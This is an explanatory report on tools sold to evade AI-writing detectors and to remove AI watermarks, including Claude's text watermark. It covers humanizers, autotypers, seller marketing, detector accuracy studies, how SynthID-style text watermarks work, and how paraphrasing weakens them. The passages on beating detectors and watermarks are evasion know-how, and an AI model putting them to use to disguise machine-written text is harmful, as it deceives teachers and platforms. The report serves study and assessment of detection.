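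Humanizer PRO (2026) makes the same argument in a press release. In the headline, the company announces a solution to an "authenticity crisis that AI detectors created", and it goes on to claim that its product bypasses "all major AI detection platforms", including Turnitin and GPTZero. It also runs an affiliate programme that pays people for bringing in customers, and invites educators to join. The release contains no good evidence that the product works, but it shows how a seller can use detectors' errors as a selling point while advertising to people whose texts a detector would flag correctly.

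Advertising on social media is often more direct. The Times investigation describes a TikTok video in which an influencer with 6.5 million followers demonstrates how Grubby AI, a combined humanizer and autotyper, can make a ChatGPT essay look like a person's work. The video was not labeled as an ad, although he had earlier identified himself as a paid partner of the app. In another series of videos, a young woman who doesn't feel like writing a lab report has Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, do it for her. Perplexity said it had ended its relationship with an advertising agency that had "taken liberties."

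Companies that advertise through influencers and agencies can benefit from promises they do not make on their own websites. This also makes the market hard to measure, since researchers who look only at official sites will see the more cautious claims. The Next Web's *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection was never the point* gives another example from the Times investigation, in which a marketer invented a teaching assistant on TikTok to promote GPTZero to students.

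### Companies that sell to both sides

GPTZero is best known for detecting AI writing, but it can also write a full paper with citations in seconds, as The Next Web reports. Grammarly's app can generate an essay, humanize it and replace phrases that might trigger a detector, while its Authorship tool helps professors look for misconduct. Several companies in this market have sold products of both kinds:

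| Company | Products for checking writing | Products for producing, altering or pre-checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Text matching, AI detector | WriteCheck (closed) |
| Grammarly | AI detector, Authorship | Text generator, humanizer, paraphrasing tool |
| GPTZero | AI detector, Replay | Paper-writing tool |
| Undetectable AI | AI detector | Humanizer |

The products differ a good deal. WriteCheck showed students a report and left them to do the rewriting, which a humanizer does for them. A text generator has many legitimate uses, and Grammarly advises students to cite AI whenever they use it in a paper. But George Cusack, who directs AI academic initiatives at Carleton College in Minnesota, told the Times that he found apps sold as "help" more troubling than those openly sold for cheating. He worried that students and teachers think of Grammarly as a harmless aid when it can do the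 whole assignment.

In June 2026, a few days after The Next Web covered the investigation, Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero. It said the purchase would help readers find out where a text came from and help writers show that their work was their own. The announcement mentions Grammarly's detector and Authorship but not its humanizer.

The deal creates a conflict of interest, because students who buy Grammarly's humanizer to avoid a flag want GPTZero to miss the humanized text, while schools pay GPTZero to catch it reliably. There is no evidence that Superhuman has deliberately weakened either product, and it could earn money from both groups without doing so, but its customers cannot easily check. Jenny Maxwell, Superhuman's head of education, has called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

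The announcements from Superhuman and Humanizer PRO both say that AI now accounts for about half of what appears on the internet, and both describe the problem as one of authenticity. Superhuman presents this as a reason to buy a detector, and Humanizer PRO as a reason to buy a tool that evades one.

### Why do students buy?

Cheating is certainly part of the answer. Moorhouse and Jia have seen students on social media celebrate low AI scores for work in which they had used AI. *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity* (Giray, 2026) also lists lack of time, lack of confidence, and rules that set an arbitrary limit on the percentage of AI text. Under such a rule, a writer may use a humanizer simply to meet the limit. Giray's explanation is plausible, but he does not estimate how many people have each motive.

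Surveys of cheating do not supply one either. According to the Times investigation, about two-thirds of American students use AI regularly for schoolwork, and about 9 percent admitted to outright cheating in one large study. Maxwell estimates that cheating makes up 10 percent of student AI use, which is a share of uses rather than of students. If one use in ten is cheating, far more than one student in ten may have cheated at some point. Students may also hide cheating from a survey, or disagree with their teachers about what counts.

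The YouGov polls are good evidence that honest students fear detectors. Bloomberg's reporters interviewed a small group, a dozen students and 11 teachers across the United States, and found anxiety about false accusations. Undergraduates were spending a lot of time on ways to defend their work. SFCC's *Faculty Help*, a college library guide, lists a New York Times report from May 2025 about students who go to extremes, such as recording their screens for hours, to prove that they did not use AI.

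These students had the same fear that humanizer companies exploit, but they responded by collecting evidence of honest work, much of it free to collect. Thibault also thinks students would be better off keeping their revision history in Google Docs or Microsoft Word than using a humanizer.

The product a student chooses gives some indication of motive. A score report is useful to anyone whom a detector might flag. An autotyper is much less useful to honest students, because anyone who drafts an essay in Google Docs already has a real version history. Students who write elsewhere and paste the text in lack that history, but they could keep the original file instead. Sales of autotypers are therefore better evidence of concealment than sales of score reports. Humanizers fall between the two, since honest writers buy them too.

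Opportunities to cheat have also grown. Goldbach cites research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a charity that works with universities. Based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, it found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assignments to a high standard with little effort. Where that is true, the detector is the main obstacle left, and a student who wants to cheat may only have to pay for a way past it.

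None of this evidence comes from a representative survey of people who bought evasion tools. Such a survey would need to cover what buyers had written themselves, what their university allowed and whether they expected a false flag. Until someone does one, any claim that most buyers are cheats, or that most are honest students afraid of being wrongly flagged, is a guess.

### False accusations and non-native writers

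Some of the fear comes from real cases. A University of Maryland article (2025) mentions a student named Marley, whose paper a detector flagged although she had used only Grammarly, which her school recommended. Using only Grammarly is a less clear defence now that it offers everything from spelling correction to whole essays. Such cases show that wrongful flags happen but not how often, because the only evidence may be the student's account and the detector's score.

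The most widely repeated figure on false accusations comes from *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

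In the same study, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and the share of essays flagged fell to about 12 percent. Honest writers could therefore have made their work less likely to be flagged by using AI. Karr and colleagues later found the opposite for published abstracts, which two newer detectors flagged far more often after AI revision. A student who acted on the first result could now be more likely to be flagged.

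People who repeat the 61 percent figure often leave out its limits. The essays were short, which makes detection harder, and the detectors were early ones that did not include Turnitin's. Turnitin later reported almost no difference between native and non-native writers in its own test, for texts of at least 300 words. The company sells its detector and has an obvious interest in that result, but there is independent evidence that bias is avoidable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built detectors using essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Their detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers.

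The GRE result may not carry over to ordinary coursework. The researchers could train and evaluate their detectors on a large collection of essays written for the same test, whereas a university runs a general-purpose detector on lab reports, literary essays and dissertations. GPTZero's claim of a false-positive rate below 1 percent across 20 languages does not settle the matter either, because a detector could do well on Spanish written by Spaniards and still do badly on their English.

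The tests on academic writing described earlier suggest that the choice of detector matters most, with Pangram and GPTZero doing far better than simple research tools. The 2023 finding was a valid warning about the detectors of the time, but it is a poor estimate for the best commercial products of 2026. Many students will not know which detector their university uses, or will check their essay with a much less accurate free one. Moorhouse and Jia say that errors on non-native writing are a particular issue in Hong Kong, which gives students there an extra reason to buy a score report.

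## Do humanizers defeat AI detectors?

Humanizers get most AI text past some detectors but very little past others. The same product can do very well in one test and badly in another a few months later. Much depends on the kind of text and whether the detector's developers have trained it on humanized writing.

### Why rewriting lowers the score

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They use a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it. AI models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If the language model gives every word a probability of one in 10, the perplexity is 10. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, GPTZero combines perplexity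 with "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies within a text.

Other detectors, including Pangram and OriginalityAI, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. They learn which features separate the two during training, so nobody has to list those features in advance.

Both methods work well on text straight from a chatbot. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI on 297 passages AI models wrote in response to simple requests, and each missed at most 1 percent. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by human authors, while OriginalityAI flagged 19.

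Humanizers also change a text's expression (how it says something) while leaving its content (what it says) mostly alone, a distinction made in *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026). Detectors react strongly to expression, so the scores of humanized text move towards the human range.

Karr and colleagues measured some of these changes in 2,568 abstracts run through Undetectable AI. Words of ten letters or more fell from 18 to 14 percent of the text, and academic vocabulary fell from 16 to 12 percent. Both features had correlated with higher detector scores before the rewriting. Their decline may explain part of the drop in scores, but the humanizer is proprietary and these correlations cannot show how it works.

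Bao and colleagues tried to make detection more robust by also looking at content. A language model reduces a text to its main points, and a detector scores this version, the original, and a version that keeps the style but weakens the content. On their own collection of humanized texts, the combination improved an existing detector by 22.3 percent on a standard measure of how well it separates AI from human writing.

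That measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Humanized but Still True?* uses it to show that rewriting can backfire. The researchers took 92 prose passages by US federal agencies, had AI models restate them in stereotypical AI style, and put the results through a freely available humanizer. Humanizing made the text easier to recognise for two detectors based on predictability, raising the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65 for Binoculars and from 0.57 to 0.69 for Fast-DetectGPT. It made the text harder to recognise for Jev, a general-purpose AI model that the researchers asked who had produced each text, and Jev's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86.

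### Training a detector on humanized text

Developers of AI detectors can buy humanizers and train their detectors on the output. Masrour and colleagues, who all worked for Pangram Labs, did this with some of the 19 tools in their January 2025 audit. They had sorted the tools into three tiers by how well the rewritten text read. Even the best tier usually made the writing worse. When asked to choose the more fluent version, GPT-4o picked the humanized text in 26 percent of cases for the best tier and in under 3 percent for the worst.

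They then trained two versions of a detector, one with humanized text in its training data and one without, and compared them with other detectors on student essays. At each detector's default threshold, the results were:

| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| RADAR | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% |
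| Pangram Labs, without humanized training text | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram Labs, with humanized training text | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

Training on humanized text greatly improved detection but made false positives more than ten times as common. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, if students humanized half of the 1,000 AI-written ones, the retrained detector would catch about 122 more AI essays than the version without this training, but it would also wrongly flag about 282 more human ones. The share of flagged essays that were written by humans would rise from 3 to 24 percent.

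Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. When the researchers set both versions to flag 5 percent of human-written essays, the version trained without humanized text caught 95.7 percent of humanized essays, and the version trained with it caught 98.3 percent. Retraining helped the detector tell human-written essays from humanized ones, but by much less than the table suggests.

The choice of training text also matters. Masrour and colleagues put both human and AI writing through the most fluent humanizers and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewriting. Adding the less fluent humanizers raised the false-positive rate to 6 percent.

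They also built a humanizer to beat their own detector, training a language model on rewrites that had evaded it. The detector still caught 93.2 percent of the resulting essays at its default threshold. This is encouraging, but they designed the attack themselves and tried only one version of it. *Humanized but Still True?* cites Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), whose paraphrasing method, guided by a detector's scores, evaded even detectors built to withstand rewriting. Ordinary paraphrasing, however, sometimes made text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag.

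### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial interest in any detector, tested a humanizer later in 2025. They started with 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, and had four AI models each produce a matching set. They then put every AI passage through StealthGPT. The share that each detector missed varied with the genre and the AI model:

| Detector | Missed before humanizing | Missed after humanizing |
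|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa, an older open-source detector | 1–51% | 15–95% |

Pangram performed well in the experiment, which supports the company's claim that a detector can withstand humanizers. But StealthGPT was one of the fluent tools that Masrour and colleagues had studied months earlier, so Pangram may have already been trained on its output. The experiment does not show how well Pangram would perform against an unfamiliar humanizer.

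None of these tests included Turnitin, which many students face. In August 2025 the company added "AI bypasser detection", meant to recognise AI text that a humanizer has altered. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) lists earlier additions, including detection of AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and Clarity, a controlled writing environment, in May 2025. Turnitin said humanizers were shifting students from using AI to actively concealing it, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025).

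Turnitin's launch notice, *You’ve asked, and we’ve listened! Launching today*, says the feature works only on English submissions. It gives no accuracy figures, so a university cannot tell from it how many humanized essays the feature would catch or how many honest students it would flag.

An independent test of Turnitin is only partial evidence on this question, because the article describing it mentions no humanized essays. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan, a Central Queensland University academic who also founded an AI company, submitted 81 essays ranging from wholly human to wholly AI-written. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. It often overstated the AI share of essays that were 15 to 40 percent AI-written, and consistently understated it for those at 70 percent or more. Josh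 Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, said the company accepts missing some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations.

### The same humanizer, two opposite results

Undetectable AI did extremely well in one 2026 test and came last in another. In the first, published in August, Karr and colleagues started with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce two revisions of each abstract and write a new one from the article. Pangram missed under 3 percent of the new abstracts before they were humanized, and GPTZero missed about 15 percent. After Undetectable AI rewrote all three versions, both detectors missed at least 96 percent of them.

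The other result comes from the October round of the AI Humanizer Benchmark, a public ranking that *Humanized but Still True?* analyses. Eleven commercial tools rewrote the same 33 AI-written texts, and seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that a person had written each result. The best tool averaged 0.96 across all texts and detectors, nine of the 11 averaged 0.60 or more, and Undetectable AI averaged 0.13. Because the texts and detectors were the same for every tool, these differences must come from the tools or their settings.

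The two tests differ in almost every other respect:

| | Karr and colleagues | *Humanized but Still True?* |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | Seven commercial detectors, unnamed |
| Texts | Research abstracts | Essays, blog posts, marketing copy, emails, forum posts and news |
| AI models that wrote them | One | Six |
| Humanizer | Version 11, one configuration | Version and settings not given |
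| Measure | Share of texts below the threshold | Average probability of human authorship |

The difference in measures cannot explain the gap. Pangram gave the humanized recent abstracts an average AI score of only 0.03 to 0.04, or a human score of about 0.96. GPTZero rated at least 96 percent of the texts as more likely human than AI, so its average human score must have been at least 0.48. If both detectors were among the benchmark's seven and had performed the same way, Undetectable AI's average human score would have been at least 0.2, even if the other five had scored every text 0. So at least one of the two detectors was either missing from the benchmark or did better there than on the abstracts.

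If Pangram or GPTZero did better in October, the kind of text could be the reason. In Epoch AI's test of AI models imitating human authors, the detectors missed 24 to 29 percent of the scientific passages but only 1 to 5 percent of the fiction. Two smaller studies also found that humanizers worked well on abstracts. *Humanization of AI-generated abstracts in oral radiology* found that after two other humanizers were used, GPTZero's detection rates were not significantly different from those for human abstracts. *AI for scientific integrity* describes a May 2025 test on ten invented computer science abstracts. After a rewriting tool altered them, GPTZero rated nine as human and Copyleaks rated all ten as human.

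GPTZero, though, also missed a large share of humanized essays, news and blog posts in the 2025 tests, so abstracts are not a special case for it. Pangram's results differed more between tests. It caught nearly all of StealthGPT's rewrites in 2025 and almost none of Undetectable AI's in 2026. Training data may explain the gap. Masrour and colleagues left Undetectable AI out of the training data for their final detector because they had put it in their lowest tier, for text at "an elementary school level" with added typos. If Pangram Labs continued to train mainly on fluent humanizers, its product may have been less able to detect this one. But both the company's training and Undetectable AI's product may have changed since then.

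Another possible explanation is that detection companies trained their products on Undetectable AI's output before the October benchmark. The version of Pangram that Epoch AI tested in June, 3.3.2, was already newer than the one in the August paper. Epoch AI did not test humanizers, so its results cannot show whether the newer version was better at detecting humanized text.

The published data are not enough to separate the effects of the detectors, texts, settings and updates. Researchers could start by running the saved August rewrites through the detectors from the October benchmark. If those detectors flagged the rewrites, the text and the humanizer's version could not be the main explanation. Researchers could then run the original abstracts through the October version of Undetectable AI to see whether its output had become easier to detect.

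### Honest editing and disguised ghostwriting

In the August experiment, detectors flagged between 38 and 80 percent of the human-written abstracts that AI had lightly revised. After Undetectable AI rewrote both these and the abstracts that AI had composed from scratch, each detector flagged no more than 4 percent. A researcher who openly used AI to improve her own abstract would therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write it and then used a humanizer to hide that.

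Whether a flag on polished writing is a mistake depends on local rules, so Karr and colleagues warn against treating the two results as the same kind of error rate. The comparison still matters to anyone who permits AI editing and acts on the scores. Changing the threshold would not help much, since Pangram flagged 80 to 85 percent of the polished recent abstracts at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.

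*Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* reports a smaller effect of editing. Light AI editing raised the average AI score from 6.5 to 20.2 percent on ZeroGPT, from 5.9 to 24.8 percent on Phrasly and from 1.6 to 3.0 percent on Grammarly. These averages do not show how many texts would cross a threshold. The editing may also have been lighter than in the August experiment, where the instructions were to improve the text generally.

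Undetectable AI also made polished abstracts less likely to be flagged. Pangram's flag rate for the recent ones fell from 80 percent to just under 4 percent. If a flag costs the writer $2,000, as in the earlier examples, that reduction is worth about $1,530. A writer who used no AI would gain only about $16 in those examples, so people who use AI within the rules may be much better customers for humanizers.

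Writers who had used no AI had nothing to gain from using a humanizer. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after Undetectable AI rewrote them, Pangram flagged 0.3 percent and GPTZero flagged 1.3 percent. The increase is small, but it may be larger with other humanizers.

Bao and colleagues propose a detector that looks at content separately from style. This might eventually help distinguish polishing, where AI rewrites a person's argument in its own style, from ghostwriting, where AI supplies both the argument and the style. However, they designed their experiments to detect AI-generated text, so a university would need separate evidence before using the method to judge whose ideas an essay contains.

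### Can people spot humanized text?

Some people can recognise humanized text without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. Five of the readers often used chatbots for writing or editing. The researchers gave them no training and did not tell them which answers were wrong. For the hardest round, the researchers had OpenAI's o1-Pro write 30 articles that avoided the clues these five said gave AI writing away. The five readers' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that round.

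GPTZero caught 47 percent of the same humanized articles and Binoculars caught 7 percent. Pangram caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged 7 percent of the human articles. With a setting designed for humanized text, it caught 97 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One caught none of the 30 humanized articles because they took informal language as a sign of human writing. Another caught 27 but also mislabelled seven human articles as AI-written. Readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing did little better than guessing, even on ordinary AI text. They labelled about half of the human articles as AI-written, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

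A university therefore cannot assume that an experienced teacher will notice humanized text, especially if the teacher does not use chatbots to write. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel of five cost $10 per article. At that rate, a panel would cost $100,000 for all 10,000 essays in the earlier example, or $9,900 for only the 990 flagged ones. Reading only the flagged essays would protect some innocent students, but it would miss any humanized essay that the detector had passed. The study used professionally edited articles and a humanizer that the researchers had made themselves, so the results may differ for student essays and commercial tools.

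### What does a buyer get?

A humanizer "works" if it lowers a text's score on a particular detector on the day of the check. A successful test against GPTZero does not show that it will beat Pangram. Even if seven commercial detectors class a text as human, another may flag it as AI. Jev gave the output of the October benchmark's most successful humanizer an average AI probability of 0.86. But Jev also classed 24 percent of the human-written federal passages as AI, so a university could not safely rely on it either.

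The lower score a humanizer produces may not last. Turnitin left existing reports unchanged after an update on 14 October 2025, but warned that a final submission could score differently from a draft checked before the update, according to the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025). A student who buys a low-scoring report could get a worse score a week later for the same text. An essay that has already passed is not automatically rescored, but a university that keeps a copy could submit it again.

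A later check may catch a humanized essay that passed when it was submitted, because detector makers can keep improving their products after the student can no longer revise the essay. For example, a Pangram Labs detector trained without humanized text missed 26.9 percent of humanized essays, while the retrained version missed only 2.5 percent. The retrained version must therefore have caught at least nine in ten of the essays that the other had missed. Some of those extra catches came from a stricter threshold, which a university might also apply in a later check.

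Humanizing can also damage the content. *Humanized but Still True?* checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived in the October benchmark. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained such details, and each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one detail in 35 to 65 percent of those texts. Most of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks, many of which were sample wordings or questions that a writer could rephrase without saying anything false. The tools altered numbers or names in 11 to 58 percent of documents. The tool with the best evasion score changed or dropped 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names.

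These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 20 documents, and the program that checked for changes made some mistakes. An AI system reviewed a sample of 31 changes that the program reported and agreed with 26 of them. The program also overlooked some real errors. In one text, advice to rest for two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before, and the program missed the change because the number two appeared elsewhere.

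Humanizers can also add false information. Jabarian and Imas reproduce an example in which StealthGPT rewrote an AI-generated article about a failed bill in North Dakota and attributed the outcome to "a recent court loss", which the source text had not mentioned. Masrour and colleagues found that some poor humanizers inserted references to publications that do not exist. Such a reference can get a student into trouble even if the detector doesn't flag the text, because a teacher can look it up and ask where it came from.

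## Do watermark removers remove watermarks?

Removers can take a visible logo off a video in seconds, and cheap tools can disguise AI images well enough to pass the checks on several social media platforms. Nobody has shown that the tools released in August 2026 for Claude's text watermark remove it. Heavy rewriting can destroy a text watermark, but the tools spread before the public had any way to check whether the watermark was gone.

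### Three kinds of mark

A watermark remover targets a mark that the AI company deliberately added, unlike a humanizer, which targets detectors that estimate from writing style whether AI wrote a text. How hard the mark is to remove depends on where it is.

A visible logo is the weakest kind of watermark. Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, puts a small cartoon cloud with eyes on its videos. Viewers can recognise it without software, but anyone who wants to remove it can also see it.

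Content credentials, the signed notes in a file's metadata, are harder to fake than a logo because software can detect changes to a signed note. But a file can easily lose them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes, though a logo would survive a screenshot.

An embedded watermark is part of the content itself. SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, imperceptibly changes the pixels of images and videos and the frequencies of sounds (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). In text, the mark lies in the choice of words, so copying and pasting the text doesn't remove it.

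### How a text watermark works

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It relies on a language model often having several good options for the next word. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them.

With the watermark, the number comes from a secret key and the words just before the gap (four words, according to Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*). The same key and words always produce the same number, but different words produce a different one, so Claude still writes "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, and readers see nothing unusual. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers afterwards and check whether the words fit them.

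One matching word proves nothing, so the detector has to add up evidence from many words. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which about eight words could have been different without changing the meaning. For each of those words, the key determines which options count as matches.

Suppose that half of the choices in ordinary text match by luck, but three-quarters match in watermarked text. They do not all match, because the watermark only works within the model's existing probabilities and sometimes the other word is much more likely. If a text has *N* choices and *M* matches, a simple test statistic is

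*z* = (*M* − *N*/2) / (½√*N*),

which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what luck would give. At the rate of eight choices per 55 words, a typical watermarked text would give these results:

| Length in words | Choices | Matches | *z* | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 8 | 6 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 220 | 32 | 24 | 2.8 | 0.35% |
| 550 | 80 | 60 | 4.5 | 0.0004% |

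Each row has the same proportion of matches, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for 60 matches out of 80 than for 6 out of 8. A university could reasonably act on the result for the longest text and should ignore the result for the shortest.

The example makes detection look easier than it is, because a detector with only the text and the key cannot identify which words had real alternatives. If it tests all 550 words equally, the 470 without real alternatives add only noise, and *z* falls from 4.5 to 1.7. Real schemes recover some of this loss by drawing more than one number for each word or by using a better statistic. In an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described in an explainer by the law firm Cravath (2023), the detector adds up a value for every short sequence of words and compares the total with a threshold.

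Some texts have little room for a watermark, however long they are. If the next word has to be "Mathematica" because the sentence is about Newton's *Principia*, there is no choice of word for the watermark key to influence. Much computer code is similar. Anthropic says that when Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, the mark can exist only in the few corrections and may be too faint to detect. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, because Claude chose every word.

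### What rewriting does to the mark

Each check depends on one word and the four before it, so changing a single word can spoil five checks. If an editor replaces 10 percent of the words at random, about 59 percent of the checks survive (0.9⁵). The *z* of the 550-word text then falls from 4.5 to 2.6, and the text would have to be almost three times as long to give the original confidence. If the editor replaces 20 percent, only 33 percent survive, and the text would have to be about nine times as long.

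A paraphrasing model described by Krishna and colleagues in 2023 evaded both watermark detection and style-based detectors. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that heavy paraphrasing by people weakened a watermark without destroying it. Their detector needed an average of about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) to recognise the paraphrased text, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. These results could both hold if paraphrasing hides the watermark in a short answer but leaves enough fragments to detect in a long one. Both studies used an earlier kind of watermark than Claude's, so the 800-token figure may not apply to Claude's.

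A humanizer may therefore remove a text watermark even if its developers never intended it to. But the damage to the text would be at least as bad as before. Raschka points out that someone without the key does not know which words carry the mark, so they have to change many words to be safe.

### The rush of August 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing. Anthropic is one of around 190 signatories to a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, a European Commission spokesperson said that providers' marks must withstand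 deliberate attacks as well as common alterations.

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, reads the Code as eventually requiring AI companies to offer free detection checks to everyone in the EU. But Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, noted on 11 August, the day Anthropic disclosed its watermark, that the company had published no detection tool for text.

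Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said he built a watermark remover on the day of the announcement. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, spent about five hours on the first version of Watermarks Remover, an open-source program he released on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The program had more than 4,500 stars by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August. Stars work like bookmarks, so they indicate interest rather than use. American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 percent in a week.

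Many of these tools concentrated on stripping metadata and hidden characters, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarizes "AI watermark removers flood the web", a report by the security news site Bleeping Computer. Stripping these does not affect Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic says contains no hidden characters. Meyer and other developers admitted that their tools could not yet do the rewriting needed to remove it. Six days later, The Next Web described Meyer's program as rewriting text too, but the program still did not guarantee that the watermark was gone.

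Some early users may have been cleaning text that had no watermark. The Next Web reported that Claude's output was watermarked from 2 August, but Anthropic explained on 14 August that "future Claude models" would produce watermarked text. If that wording is accurate, anyone who ran a remover on an existing model's output in those first days would have got unmarked text whether or not the program worked.

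Text watermark removers were an extreme case of credence goods, products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, because sellers could not test them either. SC Media also mentions the security risk that people in a hurry to remove a watermark may install unchecked software.

Many of the best-known removers were free, so this was only partly a market. Existing sellers of detection evasion began offering removers too, which needed little new development because a humanizer already rewrites text. Not all the developers were trying to help people cheat. Meyer said he supported attributing content to AI but objected to a mark that treats authorship as all or nothing.

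### What has happened since

By early December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to its older models. The EU's transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, and Anthropic's help page listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default settings that control word choice.

Detection is still not open to the public. Anthropic offers it as a private preview to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that have to check their own output. Stellman (2026) wrote in late November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still could not test for the mark.

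No independent test of the Claude removers seems to have appeared, although researchers with preview access could now run one. They would need texts of various lengths that are known to carry the watermark, and would have to compare the detector's results before and after using each tool. They would also have to check that the tool preserved the text's meaning, because replacing every word with nonsense would easily defeat the detector.

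Universities are among the organisations that can apply to check essays for Claude's watermark, but students have no official way to check their own. When students in Hong Kong had the same problem with Turnitin, unofficial sellers offered them reports. A similar market could form for watermark checks if somebody with preview access were willing to sell results.

### Removers that buyers can judge

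Anyone can see whether a visible watermark has been removed. In October 2025, soon after Sora 2 was released, at least half a dozen websites offered to remove its cloud watermark. 404 Media tried three of them for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each produced a clean-looking video within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable because the same thing had happened to earlier models within hours of release.

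A video with no visible watermark can still mislead buyers. Sora videos also carry content credentials, and OpenAI said it had internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. A customer can see that the cloud watermark is gone but cannot tell whether OpenAI could still recognise the video.

Chinese buyers of label removers can test them by posting a picture. AI companies in China have to put a hidden label in the metadata of the images they generate, and social media platforms have to tell viewers about AI content. In the Southern Metropolis Daily report *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, Yin (尹, 2026) found dozens of removal tools on second-hand trading sites, mostly for 1 to 10 yuan (about $0.14 to $1.40), although the rules forbid selling them. Many sellers promised that the images would pass the platforms' checks. One app presented as a teleprompter charged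 19.8 yuan a month for similar functions and paid members to recruit others.

The newspaper's reporters generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms, which all labelled them as AI-generated within ten minutes. The reporters then processed the same pictures with two purchased tools and the app and posted them again, and no labels appeared. The imaginary jewellery business gained a few followers within days, and one person asked how to buy the earrings.

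Yet the tools probably didn't remove the strongest watermarks. Zheng Jianpeng, a technical director at a compliance company in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that they altered metadata and disturbed the image's texture, which would not erase a real embedded watermark. The platforms missed the processed pictures because their first check relies mainly on metadata. Checking the pixels of every upload would take too much computing power and slow down posting.

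A remover therefore only has to defeat the check an institution actually runs. If platforms kept checking mainly metadata, AI companies could improve their embedded watermarks for years without affecting the Chinese trade.

### How robust are embedded watermarks?

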